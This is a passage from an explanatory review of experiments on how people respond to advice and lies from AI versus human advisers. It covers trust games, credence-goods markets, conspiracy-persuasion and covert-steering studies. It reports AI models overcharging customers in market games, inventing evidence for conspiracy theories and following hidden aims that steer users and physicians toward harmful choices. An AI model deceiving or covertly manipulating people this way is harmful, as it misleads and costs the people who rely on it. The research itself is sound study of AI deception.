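In the dice game, the adviser suggested that participants lie to the experimenter, but nobody lied to the participants about the die or the money. They knew what they had rolled and what each report would pay, so they didn't need to ask whether the adviser knew the facts or was telling the truth. Those are the questions on which people might be expected to treat a machine and a person differently. Following the advice also earned participants more money, whereas a saver who believes a lie about Fund B's fees ends up poorer.

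In the experiment, people neither dismissed advice because an AI had written it nor gave it special authority, at least when the advice suited them. This finding applies most closely to convenient lies. For example, a taxpayer who mainly wants permission to claim a doubtful deduction may accept a false assurance that it is allowed as readily from a chatbot as from an accountant. The experiment gives much less reason to expect equal responses to an unwelcome lie, such as a false claim that a repair is urgent, because listeners then have a motive to question the adviser.

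### Preferring one adviser and following both

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes studied decisions with money at stake, where people had a reason to want good advice. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?") (Antipov, 2026) describes their three experiments, which had more than 1,250 participants. Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. They then looked at some investments, made a provisional decision, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount they invested.

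In all three experiments, AI and human advice influenced people to about the same degree. One experiment also measured trust. People who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less influenced by the AI's recommendations.

Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports two experiments of this kind, with 138 and 578 participants. In the smaller experiment, participants slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for AI) to 100 (a strong preference for a human). The average weight of advice was 0.43, meaning that participants moved a little under halfway towards the recommendation, with no difference between the two advisers. People with strong preferences gave more weight to the adviser they preferred, so the equal averages include some people who discount advice from AI and others who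 discount advice from humans.

One explanation for the mismatch between preference and behaviour is that people compare a human with an AI when asked which adviser they prefer, but only have to decide whether the advice makes sense when given a single recommendation. Musso found that different factors predicted people's preferences and their use of advice, and that a stated intention to take the advice predicted its use better than a preference for one adviser did.

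Preferences may still matter outside the laboratory, where people can choose their advisers. A person who prefers humans can avoid the chatbot and so never hear its advice, true or false. The result is also not universal in finance. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 3,600 US participants responded to forecasts for the S&P 500 share index and preferred those from human analysts.

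In a more recent experiment with a current model, people thought better of the AI than of the human adviser, but this didn't change their behaviour either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some decided alone, and others first discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was a person or an AI.

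Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and found its advice more convincing by a similar margin. Yet those who talked to ChatGPT donated £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a person and £30.40 for those who decided alone. None of the differences in donations was statistically significant. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed the adviser was human, but the donation results were the same when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who did.

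This is weak evidence that AI and human advisers have equal influence, because neither changed how much people gave. The amount participants had in mind before the conversation accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave. The advisers seldom disagreed with them. ChatGPT endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations and human advisers did so in 47%, and outright challenges were very rare. The amounts ChatGPT suggested averaged £36.70, very close to the human advisers' £35.90. ChatGPT adapted to the person it was advising in these conversations, but when the researchers asked it directly how to divide the £97 prize, it gave all of it to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts.

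In the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, the AI raised almost 15p more of a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did. A proportional lead in the lottery experiment would be more than £14. The data of Maier and colleagues rule that out, since their confidence interval runs from about £8 less after talking to ChatGPT than after talking to a person to about £3 more. The charities and participants differed, but the advisers' goals are a likely reason for the contrast, because ChatGPT was told to give advice and the fundraising AI was told to persuade. Anyone who lies also has a goal, so the fundraising experiment is probably the better guide to what an AI liar could do.

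People do not always respond alike to AI and human advice about generosity, even without live persuasion. Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Babin and Chauhan in which people playing economic games behaved more generously after human advice than after AI advice.

### Belief in labelled statements

A lie works only if the listener believes something false, so experiments that measure belief are more relevant to lies than experiments that measure how people invest or donate after a recommendation. Buchanan and Hickman (2023), in *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, planned an experiment in which 450 people would read paragraphs by humans and by ChatGPT and decide whether to trust them. Participants could earn a bonus for correctly judging whether a paragraph contained errors, or pay for a fact-check and receive a smaller bonus for certain. Buchanan explained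 in *My new working paper with Will Hickman is up on SSRN* (2023), on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, that a reader who thinks a paragraph is accurate has no reason to pay, so buying a fact-check is a sign of doubt.

When labels showed whether ChatGPT or a person had written each paragraph, participants were equally sceptical of both. Participants who had to guess were more trusting of paragraphs they believed a person had written. This second result is harder to interpret, because a reader who notices something odd in a paragraph may distrust it and, for the same reason, attribute it to ChatGPT. Labels avoid that problem, but they also unexpectedly led participants to buy more fact-checks overall.

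Labels made no difference to persuasion on political questions either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, researchers showed 1,601 Americans messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief cannot easily explain their lack of effect.

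Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, found evidence against this view: students relied much more on advice from ChatGPT than on advice from fellow students. They asked 87 students at the University of Osaka to estimate what percentage of each of 30 news articles a human, rather than an AI, had written. After a first estimate, each student saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or a fellow student and could then revise. The two kinds of advice were almost equally accurate, scoring 0.721 and 0.719 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On average, students moved 59% of the way from their first estimate to the advised one when the advice came from ChatGPT, and 33% of the way when it came from a fellow student (weights of advice of 0.59 and 0.33).

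The advice was a bare number, so ChatGPT could not have influenced the students through longer or more confident arguments. Its influence more likely came from their beliefs about the adviser. They may reasonably have expected an AI to be good at recognising AI writing, which would make this task unusual. In 2025, Fu and Hanaki added a group advised by experts in linguistics. The weight of advice was 0.55 for the experts, 0.51 for ChatGPT and 0.32 for students from earlier sessions.

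This ordering suggests that people give weight to whichever adviser they think is competent, and that a fellow student is a low standard of comparison. If so, an adviser's identity matters mainly through apparent expertise, and an AI and a human would influence investments equally when people think they know about the same amount. The heavier reliance on ChatGPT also had a drawback, because when its estimates were poor, its advice was less likely than a fellow student's to improve the final answer.

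### Why equal responses to advice may hide unequal responses to lies

In most of these experiments, the advice was honest, or the researchers did not examine whether it was accurate. Musso and Kappes, for example, did not test the accuracy of the investment advice. Even if people follow AI and human advisers equally often in general, they might still fall for one adviser's lies more often than the other's.

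An average over true and false advice can easily hide a difference in how people respond to false advice from AI and human advisers. In the quiz by Schoenegger and colleagues, people followed Claude more often than human advisers, and the gap was about three times as large for false answers as for true ones. If 90% of the advice had been true, the overall follow rates would have been 84.3% for Claude and 80.1% for humans. A researcher who saw only those two figures might conclude that people treated the advisers almost alike.

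A small experiment would probably miss such a gap altogether. For two follow rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent decisions needed for each adviser is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The gap of about 4 points in the overall follow rate would take around 1,300 decisions per adviser to detect. Looking only at false advice, where the gap was about 10 points, would reduce this to about 350. The 30-point gap between GPT-5 and human advisers in the final discussions of Jones and colleagues would take only about 40. Leib and colleagues had about 200 people in each group, enough to detect a gap as large as GPT-5's but probably not one as small as Claude's.

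The more direct approach is to deliberately give people false advice and pay them for choosing well. The University of Bayreuth (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between investment providers, one of which was always cheaper for the amount they had decided to invest. They chose alone or with help from an AI chatbot, a bank's AI chatbot or a human financial adviser, and the researchers controlled whether the advice was correct or biased. AI advice helped people when it was correct, but when it was biased it strongly steered them towards a more expensive provider.

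AI and human liars might not mislead people equally, even if people responded identically to identical lies. The experiments that found equal responses mostly used fixed texts or single recommendations, but a liar in conversation has to answer questions, as Claude did when it invented a monastery registry. An experiment that gives both advisers the same text cannot measure how much such answers add to the deception.

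## The view that people trust AI advisers less, at a cost

Some evidence suggests that people expect less goodwill from an AI than from a person, and so are less willing to deal with it. This would limit what an AI could take from them by lying, but they would also lose out whenever it would have treated them well. The evidence comes mainly from experimental markets and trust games, in which people decide whether to risk their own money by relying on another player.

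### Three ways to cheat a customer

Economists study this decision in markets for credence goods, which are services, such as repairs, whose necessity the buyer cannot judge. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) use a garage to illustrate three kinds of fraud. A mechanic overtreats by replacing more parts than the car needs, undertreats by doing too little to get it working, and overcharges by billing for a filter they never changed.

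Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, adapted their market game to compare human and AI experts. Each of four consumers has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and does not know which. Four experts each post a price for a small treatment and a price for a big one, and each consumer approaches one expert or stays out of the market. The expert then learns what the problem is, supplies a treatment and charges one of the two posted prices. The small treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only a small problem, while the big treatment costs 6 and solves either. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer, and staying out is worth 1.6. The table shows the possible outcomes if an expert charges 4 for the small treatment and 8 for the big one.

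| Problem | Treatment supplied | Price charged | Consumer earns | Expert earns | Type of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big | Big | 8 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Big | Small | 4 | −4 | 2 | Undertreatment |
| Big | Small | 8 | −8 | 6 | Undertreatment and overcharging |
| Small | Small | 4 | 6 | 2 | None |
| Small | Big | 8 | 2 | 2 | Overtreatment |
| Small | Small | 8 | 2 | 6 | Overcharging |

An honest expert leaves the consumer with 4 on average. An expert who cares only about profit always supplies the small treatment and charges 8, which leaves the consumer with an average loss of 3. If the consumer believes the expert is honest with probability q, approaching the expert is worth 4q − 3(1 − q) on average. Staying out is worth 1.6, so the consumer should approach the expert only if q is above about 0.66.

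The experts in this game send no messages, so they cannot lie in words. But an expert who provides the small treatment and charges for the big one acts much like a mechanic who writes a false bill.

Two rules can restrict fraud. Liability requires the expert to solve the problem, which prevents undertreatment, and verifiability requires the expert to charge for the treatment actually supplied, which prevents overcharging. In an experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that liability made the market much more efficient, while verifiability had little effect.

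### Markets with human and AI experts

Erlei first ran the game with about 300 human experts and 305 human consumers. They played only once under each set of rules, so experts had no reputation to protect. Even so, only 15% to 20% of experts chose to overcharge, and about 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four potential customers. Without any rules, 66% of consumers approached an expert.

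In the next experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from late 2024, replaced the human experts. Erlei instructed it to maximise its own payoff, which went to a human participant. Consumers knew that the experts were AI models acting for other people, but didn't know the models' objective. One version of Claude had only the game's instructions. A second also had data from simulated markets between AI models, and a third had the instructions and data from the earlier human markets.

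Without rules, every version gave everyone the small treatment and charged them for the big one. The table compares the results with those of the human market. Incomes are totals for a group of four. Those for AI experts are based on Erlei's estimates of how they differ from incomes in the human market, adjusted for the mix of big and small problems.

| Rules | Expert | Consumers who approached an expert | Consumers' income | Experts' income |
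|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Human | 66% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| | AI, instructions only | 44% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| | AI, with data from AI markets | 50% | −1.5 | 9.2 |
| | AI, with data from human markets | 47% | −0.9 | 8.5 |
| Liability | Human | 78% | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| | AI, instructions only | 78% | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| | AI, with data from AI markets | 77% | 13.0 | 5.6 |
| | AI, with data from human markets | 77% | 6.8 | 11.7 |

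Consumers were clearly less willing to approach an AI when nothing protected them from fraud. High prices cannot explain this, at least for the AI given only instructions, because it charged 5 for the big treatment, less than most human experts did. When experts were liable, the gap disappeared. This suggests that consumers feared being cheated but had no general objection to dealing with an AI.

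Consumers were right to be cautious. They trusted these AI experts less than human ones, but still too much. A consumer who approached the AI that charged 5 would earn nothing on average, so each consumer who stayed away was 1.6 better off. Four consumers who all stayed away would have earned 6.4 between them, more than consumers earned with any of the AI experts when there were no rules.

Prices could also remove the distrust. Under verifiability, the AI with data from human markets charged 4 and 8, as in the example above, so it earned 2 from either treatment and had nothing to gain by cheating. Consumers approached it about as often as they approached human experts (67% and 66%). It gave them the small treatment regardless, and their income was 4.9 lower per group than with human experts. Consumers' low expectations of AI therefore did little to protect them when the AI had no visible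 incentive to cheat.

Most of the gains from using AI went to the experts. Without rules, total income was 61% of the highest possible with human experts and just under 40% with AI experts, yet the AI experts earned more. Under liability the totals were similar, but two of the three AI versions more than doubled the experts' income by charging 8. A business could therefore profit from using an AI that makes its customers worse off, even if it drives some of them away.

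None of these AI experts was honest without liability, so distrust limited people's losses and did not make them miss out on gains from honest experts. The clearest example of missed gains comes from simulated markets in which Claude played both the consumers and the experts. Without liability, no AI consumer approached an AI expert. This was sensible when the experts had no stated objective or were maximising their own payoff, because those experts cheated. But the AI consumers also avoided experts that Erlei had instructed to maximise the two players' total payoff, and these experts would mostly have treated them honestly.

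### When consumers know the AI's objective

In the last experiment, human experts could delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to Claude, and a large majority did. For some experts, Claude's objective was fixed at maximising the expert's payoff. Others could choose the objective. Most of them chose to maximise either their own payoff or the total payoff, and 20% chose fairness. The 610 human consumers saw which experts had delegated to Claude, and some also learned its objective. The table shows the results without rules, with incomes per person.

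| Claude's objective | Did consumers know it? | Consumers who approached an expert | Consumer's income | Expert's income | Share of possible total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 | 74% |
| | No | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 52% |
| Fixed on the expert's payoff | Yes | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| | No | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 51% |

Where experts had chosen the AI's objective, telling consumers what it was raised each consumer's income by 1.2. Some of the increase came from people who would otherwise have stayed out, and the rest came from better choices between experts. The share of consumers choosing a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%, while the share choosing one that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. The share choosing human experts who had not delegated also fell. Consumers seem to have cared much more about the expert's objective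 than about whether the expert was a human or an AI.

When consumers did not know that the AI was self-interested, 70% approached an expert, and they earned less on average than the 1.6 they would have had by staying out. The self-interested AI attracted many of them with low prices. In markets where all four experts had delegated to Claude, only 51% approached one, close to the rate in the earlier markets with only AI experts.

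When consumers saw an AI's objective, it was always the one the expert had given it. Erlei points out that without regulation, self-interested experts would have an incentive to claim a better objective than the real one.

### Trust games with AI partners

In a trust game, one player decides how much money to entrust to another. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) gave each of 400 US residents ten tokens worth a penny apiece. They tripled whatever a participant sent to a second player, who could return any amount. They described the second player as a human or an AI agent, with a skill of 1 or 10 out of 10. They varied the player's warmth by saying that the player "wants what's best for you" or "wants what's best for them".

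Participants sent 5.58 tokens to humans on average and 4.89 to AI agents. The whole difference came from players described as out for themselves.

| Description of the second player | Tokens sent to a human | Tokens sent to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wants what's best for you | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| Wants what's best for them | 4.85 | 3.47 |

One interpretation is that people expect even a selfish person to feel some obligation to share, but do not expect this of a selfish AI. That would have been a good guess in Erlei's markets, where most human experts were honest despite the incentive to cheat and the self-interested Claude never was. Warmth mattered more than skill for trust in AI, contrary to Samson and Zaleskiewicz's prediction, and skill had a similar effect for AI and human players. Warmth also mattered more for AI than for humans, but that difference was only just significant (p = 0.04),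 and the stakes were tiny. Participants may also have sent less to AI agents because they cared less about an AI's earnings, whatever they expected to get back.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, avoided that last problem by having ChatGPT decide on behalf of a real participant, who kept the earnings. In the main experiment, 2,905 people played five games. About two-thirds of them made separate decisions for a partner who decided for themselves and a partner for whom ChatGPT decided. The rest made a single decision without knowing whether their partner or ChatGPT would be deciding. Of those who made separate decisions, 74% trusted the human in the trust game and 62% trusted ChatGPT. They also cooperated less with ChatGPT (49% compared with 56%) in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by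 defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants who did not know whether they were facing a human or ChatGPT behaved much as the others did towards humans.

This distrust was harmful in some games but not in others. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT that Dvorak and colleagues used returned little money in the trust game, so people were right to be wary of it there. But it always cooperated in the stag hunt, where two players earn 8 each if both cooperate, and a player who refuses to cooperate with a cooperative partner earns 5. A participant who refused to cooperate with ChatGPT therefore lost 3, and the person who received ChatGPT's earnings lost 7. About 30% of participants refused, compared with 24% when a human made the decision. Mistaken distrust of the AI therefore caused a real loss, but only for about 6 in 100 participants beyond those who would have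 refused a human too. Deciding about a human and an AI side by side may also have encouraged people to treat them differently.

These experiments gave people no chance to learn how their partner behaved. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 participants in total. Telling people which potential partners were bots made them choose the bots less at first, but they gradually came to choose bots more often than humans as they learned how each behaved. The loss of gains may therefore be at least partly temporary when people deal repeatedly with a trustworthy AI.

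People do not expect the worst of AI in every game. Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* describes a laboratory experiment in which people played a number-guessing game for money and chose lower numbers against AI models than against humans. According to the study's title, people "expect rationality and cooperation" from such opponents.

### Promises written by ChatGPT

People also use AI to write messages to each other, and the recipient may wonder whether the sender means them. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) tested this with promises. Player A could stay out, which gave both players £1.25, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could keep £3.50 and leave A with nothing, or take £2.50 and roll a die that gave A a five-in-six chance of £3. A saw only the payoff, so B could blame a broken promise on bad luck.

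One group could not communicate. In a second, B could write A a message. In a third, B could either write a message or pick one of five ChatGPT-written promises to roll the die. Both players knew that these promises were available. Bogliacino and colleagues had chosen promises that readers in an earlier test often mistook for human writing.

| | No messages | Human messages only | ChatGPT's promises available |
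|---|---|---|---|
| B promised to roll | – | 56% | 82% |
| A trusted B | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| A trusted B after a promise | – | 62% | 57% |
| B rolled the die | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| B rolled after promising to | – | 79% | 78% |

When ChatGPT's promises were available, B made promises much more often and kept them just as reliably. Bogliacino and colleagues had expected untrustworthy players to leave the promising to ChatGPT, but found no sign of this. A believed promises 5 percentage points less often, but with 100 promises in one group and 148 in the other, that gap could easily be due to chance. Silence became more damaging, as only 9 of the 32 A players who received no message trusted B.

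When ChatGPT's promises were available, trusting B after a promise paid £1.95 on average (78% of five-sixths of £3), 70p more than staying out. The 43% who stayed out therefore gave up money on average, but so did the 38% who stayed out after receiving a promise when B had to write it. Most of the loss came from a general reluctance to believe strangers, and at most a small part came from ChatGPT's involvement.

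### Expected goodwill and expected competence

Surveys of trust seem to contradict the trust games, in which people trusted human strangers more than AI. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, asked 289 people in China and 288 in the United States to rate the trustworthiness of different people and kinds of AI. In both countries, participants trusted AI less than family and close friends but more than strangers. Americans trusted software such as chatbots about as much as relatives they did not know well and ordinary friends, while Chinese participants trusted it more than they trusted those groups.

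The survey did not specify what participants would be trusting the AI to do, and its examples of AI included robotic vacuum cleaners. Samson and Zaleskiewicz distinguish confidence in someone's competence from belief in their good intentions. Someone can trust a vacuum cleaner to clean the floor without expecting goodwill from it. A trust game mainly measures expected goodwill, because anyone can return a few tokens. Erlei's market also removed differences in competence by giving every expert a perfect diagnosis.

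Whether people follow advice depends on how often they expect the adviser to lie and how often they expect it to make honest mistakes. Suppose a saver thinks an acquaintance would lie about which fund is cheaper 10% of the time and misread the fees 30% of the time, while a chatbot would lie 20% of the time but misread the fees only 5% of the time. By the earlier formula for combining lies with honest mistakes, the acquaintance's advice would be right 66% of the time and the chatbot's 77%. The saver should rely more on the chatbot despite expecting it to lie twice as often, and will usually believe its lies as well as its honest advice.

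People seem to separate the two kinds of trust. In *A race to belief* (2025), 102 Colombian university students chose whether to get information from an AI or a human in 30 imaginary situations. They tended to prefer the AI for factual questions and the human for social ones.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer labelled as ChatGPT's and let them change their own. On a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated ChatGPT's intelligence at 59 on average and its capacity for feelings such as guilt and happiness at 12. Those who rated its intelligence higher followed its advice much more often, while those who rated its capacity for feelings higher followed it slightly less often.

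When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers, so following it did not improve accuracy. The experiment had no group that received the same advice labelled as human, and a capacity for feelings is not the same as goodwill. Still, it shows that people will often follow an adviser they believe to be almost incapable of guilt.

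Goodwill can still matter for advice when the listener has a lot to lose or knows someone who cares about them. In research described in PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*, people generally preferred a romantic partner's investment advice to an AI's. Feeling that the adviser cared about their financial well-being influenced them more than the adviser's ability to analyse data. This matches the high ratings that Zhang and colleagues found for close friends and family. However, few people have a partner who knows much about fund fees.

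Expecting little goodwill from an AI is therefore most likely to protect people when it sells them something and they can see how it would profit from cheating them. The quiz experiments suggest that this expectation protects people much less when they ask an AI a factual question and see no reason for it to lie. People may also be starting to expect more goodwill from AI, since ChatGPT-5.5 seemed much more trustworthy than a human adviser in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues.

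## Whether people can tell an AI adviser's lies from its true statements

How much harm an AI adviser can do by lying depends on how often people notice the lies, and the three views lead to different predictions about this. If AI advisers mislead people more than human advisers do, one reason might be that their lies are harder to tell from their true statements. If people respond to both kinds of adviser alike, they should be about equally bad at spotting lies from either. If people trust an AI adviser less, their suspicion might protect them, but only if they doubt its lies more than its true statements.

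The quiz with Claude and the discussions with GPT-5 are among the few experiments in which both AI and human advisers gave true and false advice. In both, people were worse at telling true advice from false when it came from the AI, but the differences could be due to chance. Most other experiments that vary the truth of AI advice have no human adviser, so they can show whether people distinguish an AI's lies from its true statements, but not whether they would do better with a human adviser.

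People can also reject a lie without realizing it is a lie. A saver who has seen the fee sheets will not believe an adviser's false claim that Fund B is cheaper, but may think the adviser made an honest mistake. Several experimenters therefore asked participants what they thought of the adviser and also recorded what they believed or chose.

### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the GPT-4o conspiracy experiments mentioned earlier and a later one that used newer models. The 3,996 participants, all American adults, each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 then chatted by text with an AI, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments,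 the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so an AI that argued for a theory was almost always defending a falsehood.

Participants started near the middle of the scale, so their belief in the theory could rise about as much as it could fall. In the quiz, most people would have chosen the right answer anyway, so advice had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it. The table shows how far beliefs moved, in points. It leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly declined to promote the theories, and an experiment in which the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims.

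| AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The truth was not consistently more persuasive. With GPT-4o, the effects of arguing for and against the theories were statistically indistinguishable, and the confidence intervals rule out an average advantage for the truth of more than about 4 points. Among the newer models, Gemini was more persuasive when it argued against the theories, and Claude was more persuasive when it argued for them.

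GPT-4o made about 13 checkable claims per conversation. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, slightly less than the average in each. If participants had been catching the false claims, these conversations should have been the most persuasive. The comparison was not randomised, so the AI's accuracy may have depended on the theory and on what the participant asked. But the result fits the researchers' interpretation that people respond to claims that look like facts, and cannot check them during a conversation.

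Large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth, a difference that the averages hide. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The pattern was the same with the newer models. Misleading arguments convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while arguments against a theory led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

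Participants also thought better of the AI when it was misleading them. In the first experiment, those who heard the AI argue for a theory rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 among those who heard it argue against one. The misled group also reported learning more new information (6.15 versus 5.14 out of 10) and found the AI more collaborative, while both groups considered it about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more in the misled group (0.52 versus 0.37 points on a seven-point scale). This may be because participants had picked theories they half believed, so an AI that argued against one was challenging their judgment.

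People who trusted AI more at the outset were swayed more by both its true statements and its lies, while frequent users of AI were swayed less. A general distrust of AI might therefore protect people from its lies, but it would also make them less responsive when the AI is right.

Afterwards, the researchers told misled participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI with a transcript of the conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, to slightly below where it had started. One participant was 49% sure at first that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and 10% sure after the correction. In the last experiment, participants who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation,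 and they kept their new scepticism. However, participants received these corrections immediately, along with an admission that the AI might have deceived them, and people who are lied to outside experiments can rarely count on either.

Participants also seemed reluctant to spread a theory the AI had led them to believe. In the last experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour rose by about 9 points with Claude or Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

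This gap does not mean that participants had seen through the AI. Someone who thinks a theory is 70% likely to be true may still keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, and Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care when they might be sharing something false. The gap was just as large among participants whose beliefs had not moved towards the AI's position. Such caution could slow the spread of a lie, but it would not protect a saver, who can buy Fund B without telling anyone.

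### Advisers with a hidden aim

People have a more familiar reason to suspect an adviser who recommends a product. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 participants to make financial and emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Participants rated four options, one of which was the best for the situation described, then discussed the decision with an AI for at least ten turns and rated the options again. PNAS published the final version of the paper, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*.

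Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes three versions of an AI adviser, each used with different participants. The first simply tried to help. The second had a hidden aim, set by instructions that awarded it 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for another inferior option and none for the best one. The third had the same aim and a set of established persuasion tactics.

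The odds of preferring the inferior option were 5 to 8 times as high with the AI that had a hidden aim as with the neutral AI. For example, if one person in five would have preferred it after talking to the neutral AI, five times the odds would mean more than half. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points in the financial cases and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding persuasion tactics did not reliably make the AI more effective.

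Most participants called the AI helpful even when it had a hidden aim. In the financial cases, 86.8% and 78.9% found the two versions with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral version. In the emotional cases, the figures were 86.5% and 75.6%, compared with 87.2%. The lower ratings suggest that some people sensed a problem, and a few mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked. But the choices were hypothetical, so participants had little reason to be on guard. An AI with a hidden aim can also steer people with selective truths, so the experiment measures responses to deception in general, not only to lies.

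Experts with professional reasons to be careful did not do much better. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, asked 225 physicians to make decisions about patients in neurocritical care, their own field, with help from an AI. The physicians did not know that the AI had instructions to steer them towards the correct option in some cases and a harmful one in others. They made harmful decisions 2% of the time when it steered them towards the correct option, and 49% when it steered them towards harm. The share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%.

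Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision with the misleading AI, and 141 of those reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians said they suspected that it was systematically steering them. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. This study also had no human adviser for comparison, and a senior colleague with the same instructions might also have misled many of the physicians.

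Asking people about an adviser's influence may miss much of it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent to help them analyse data. For each of several decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would recommend. The agent argued for that option honestly, so there was no lie to detect. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. People who do not realise that an argument came from their adviser will find it hard to report that the adviser misled them.

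### False explanations and confident errors

An earlier experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a lie becomes more convincing when the AI gives reasons for it. It used GPT-3, a far weaker model than those available today. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, the AI labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of this feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw an explanation.

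One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, a provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". People shown the deceptive explanation read that the headline was true, along with a description of a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. Deceptive verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Deceptive explanations increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

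Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They were not necessarily better arguments, because Danry and colleagues measured how far each rating moved, and a person who already doubts a false headline has little room to move when the AI confirms that it is false. The trivia items are another concern. In the paper's own example, the statement that a plane's black box is black counts as true and the explanation that it is orange counts as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

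Danry and colleagues checked whether each explanation, if true, would prove the AI's verdict. The claim that Fund B must be cheaper because a famous bank runs it would fail this check, since the bank's fame has no bearing on the fees. When a deceptive explanation failed the check, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower, but there was no significant effect on belief in true headlines. Scoring higher on a short test of reflective thinking did not significantly protect people. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

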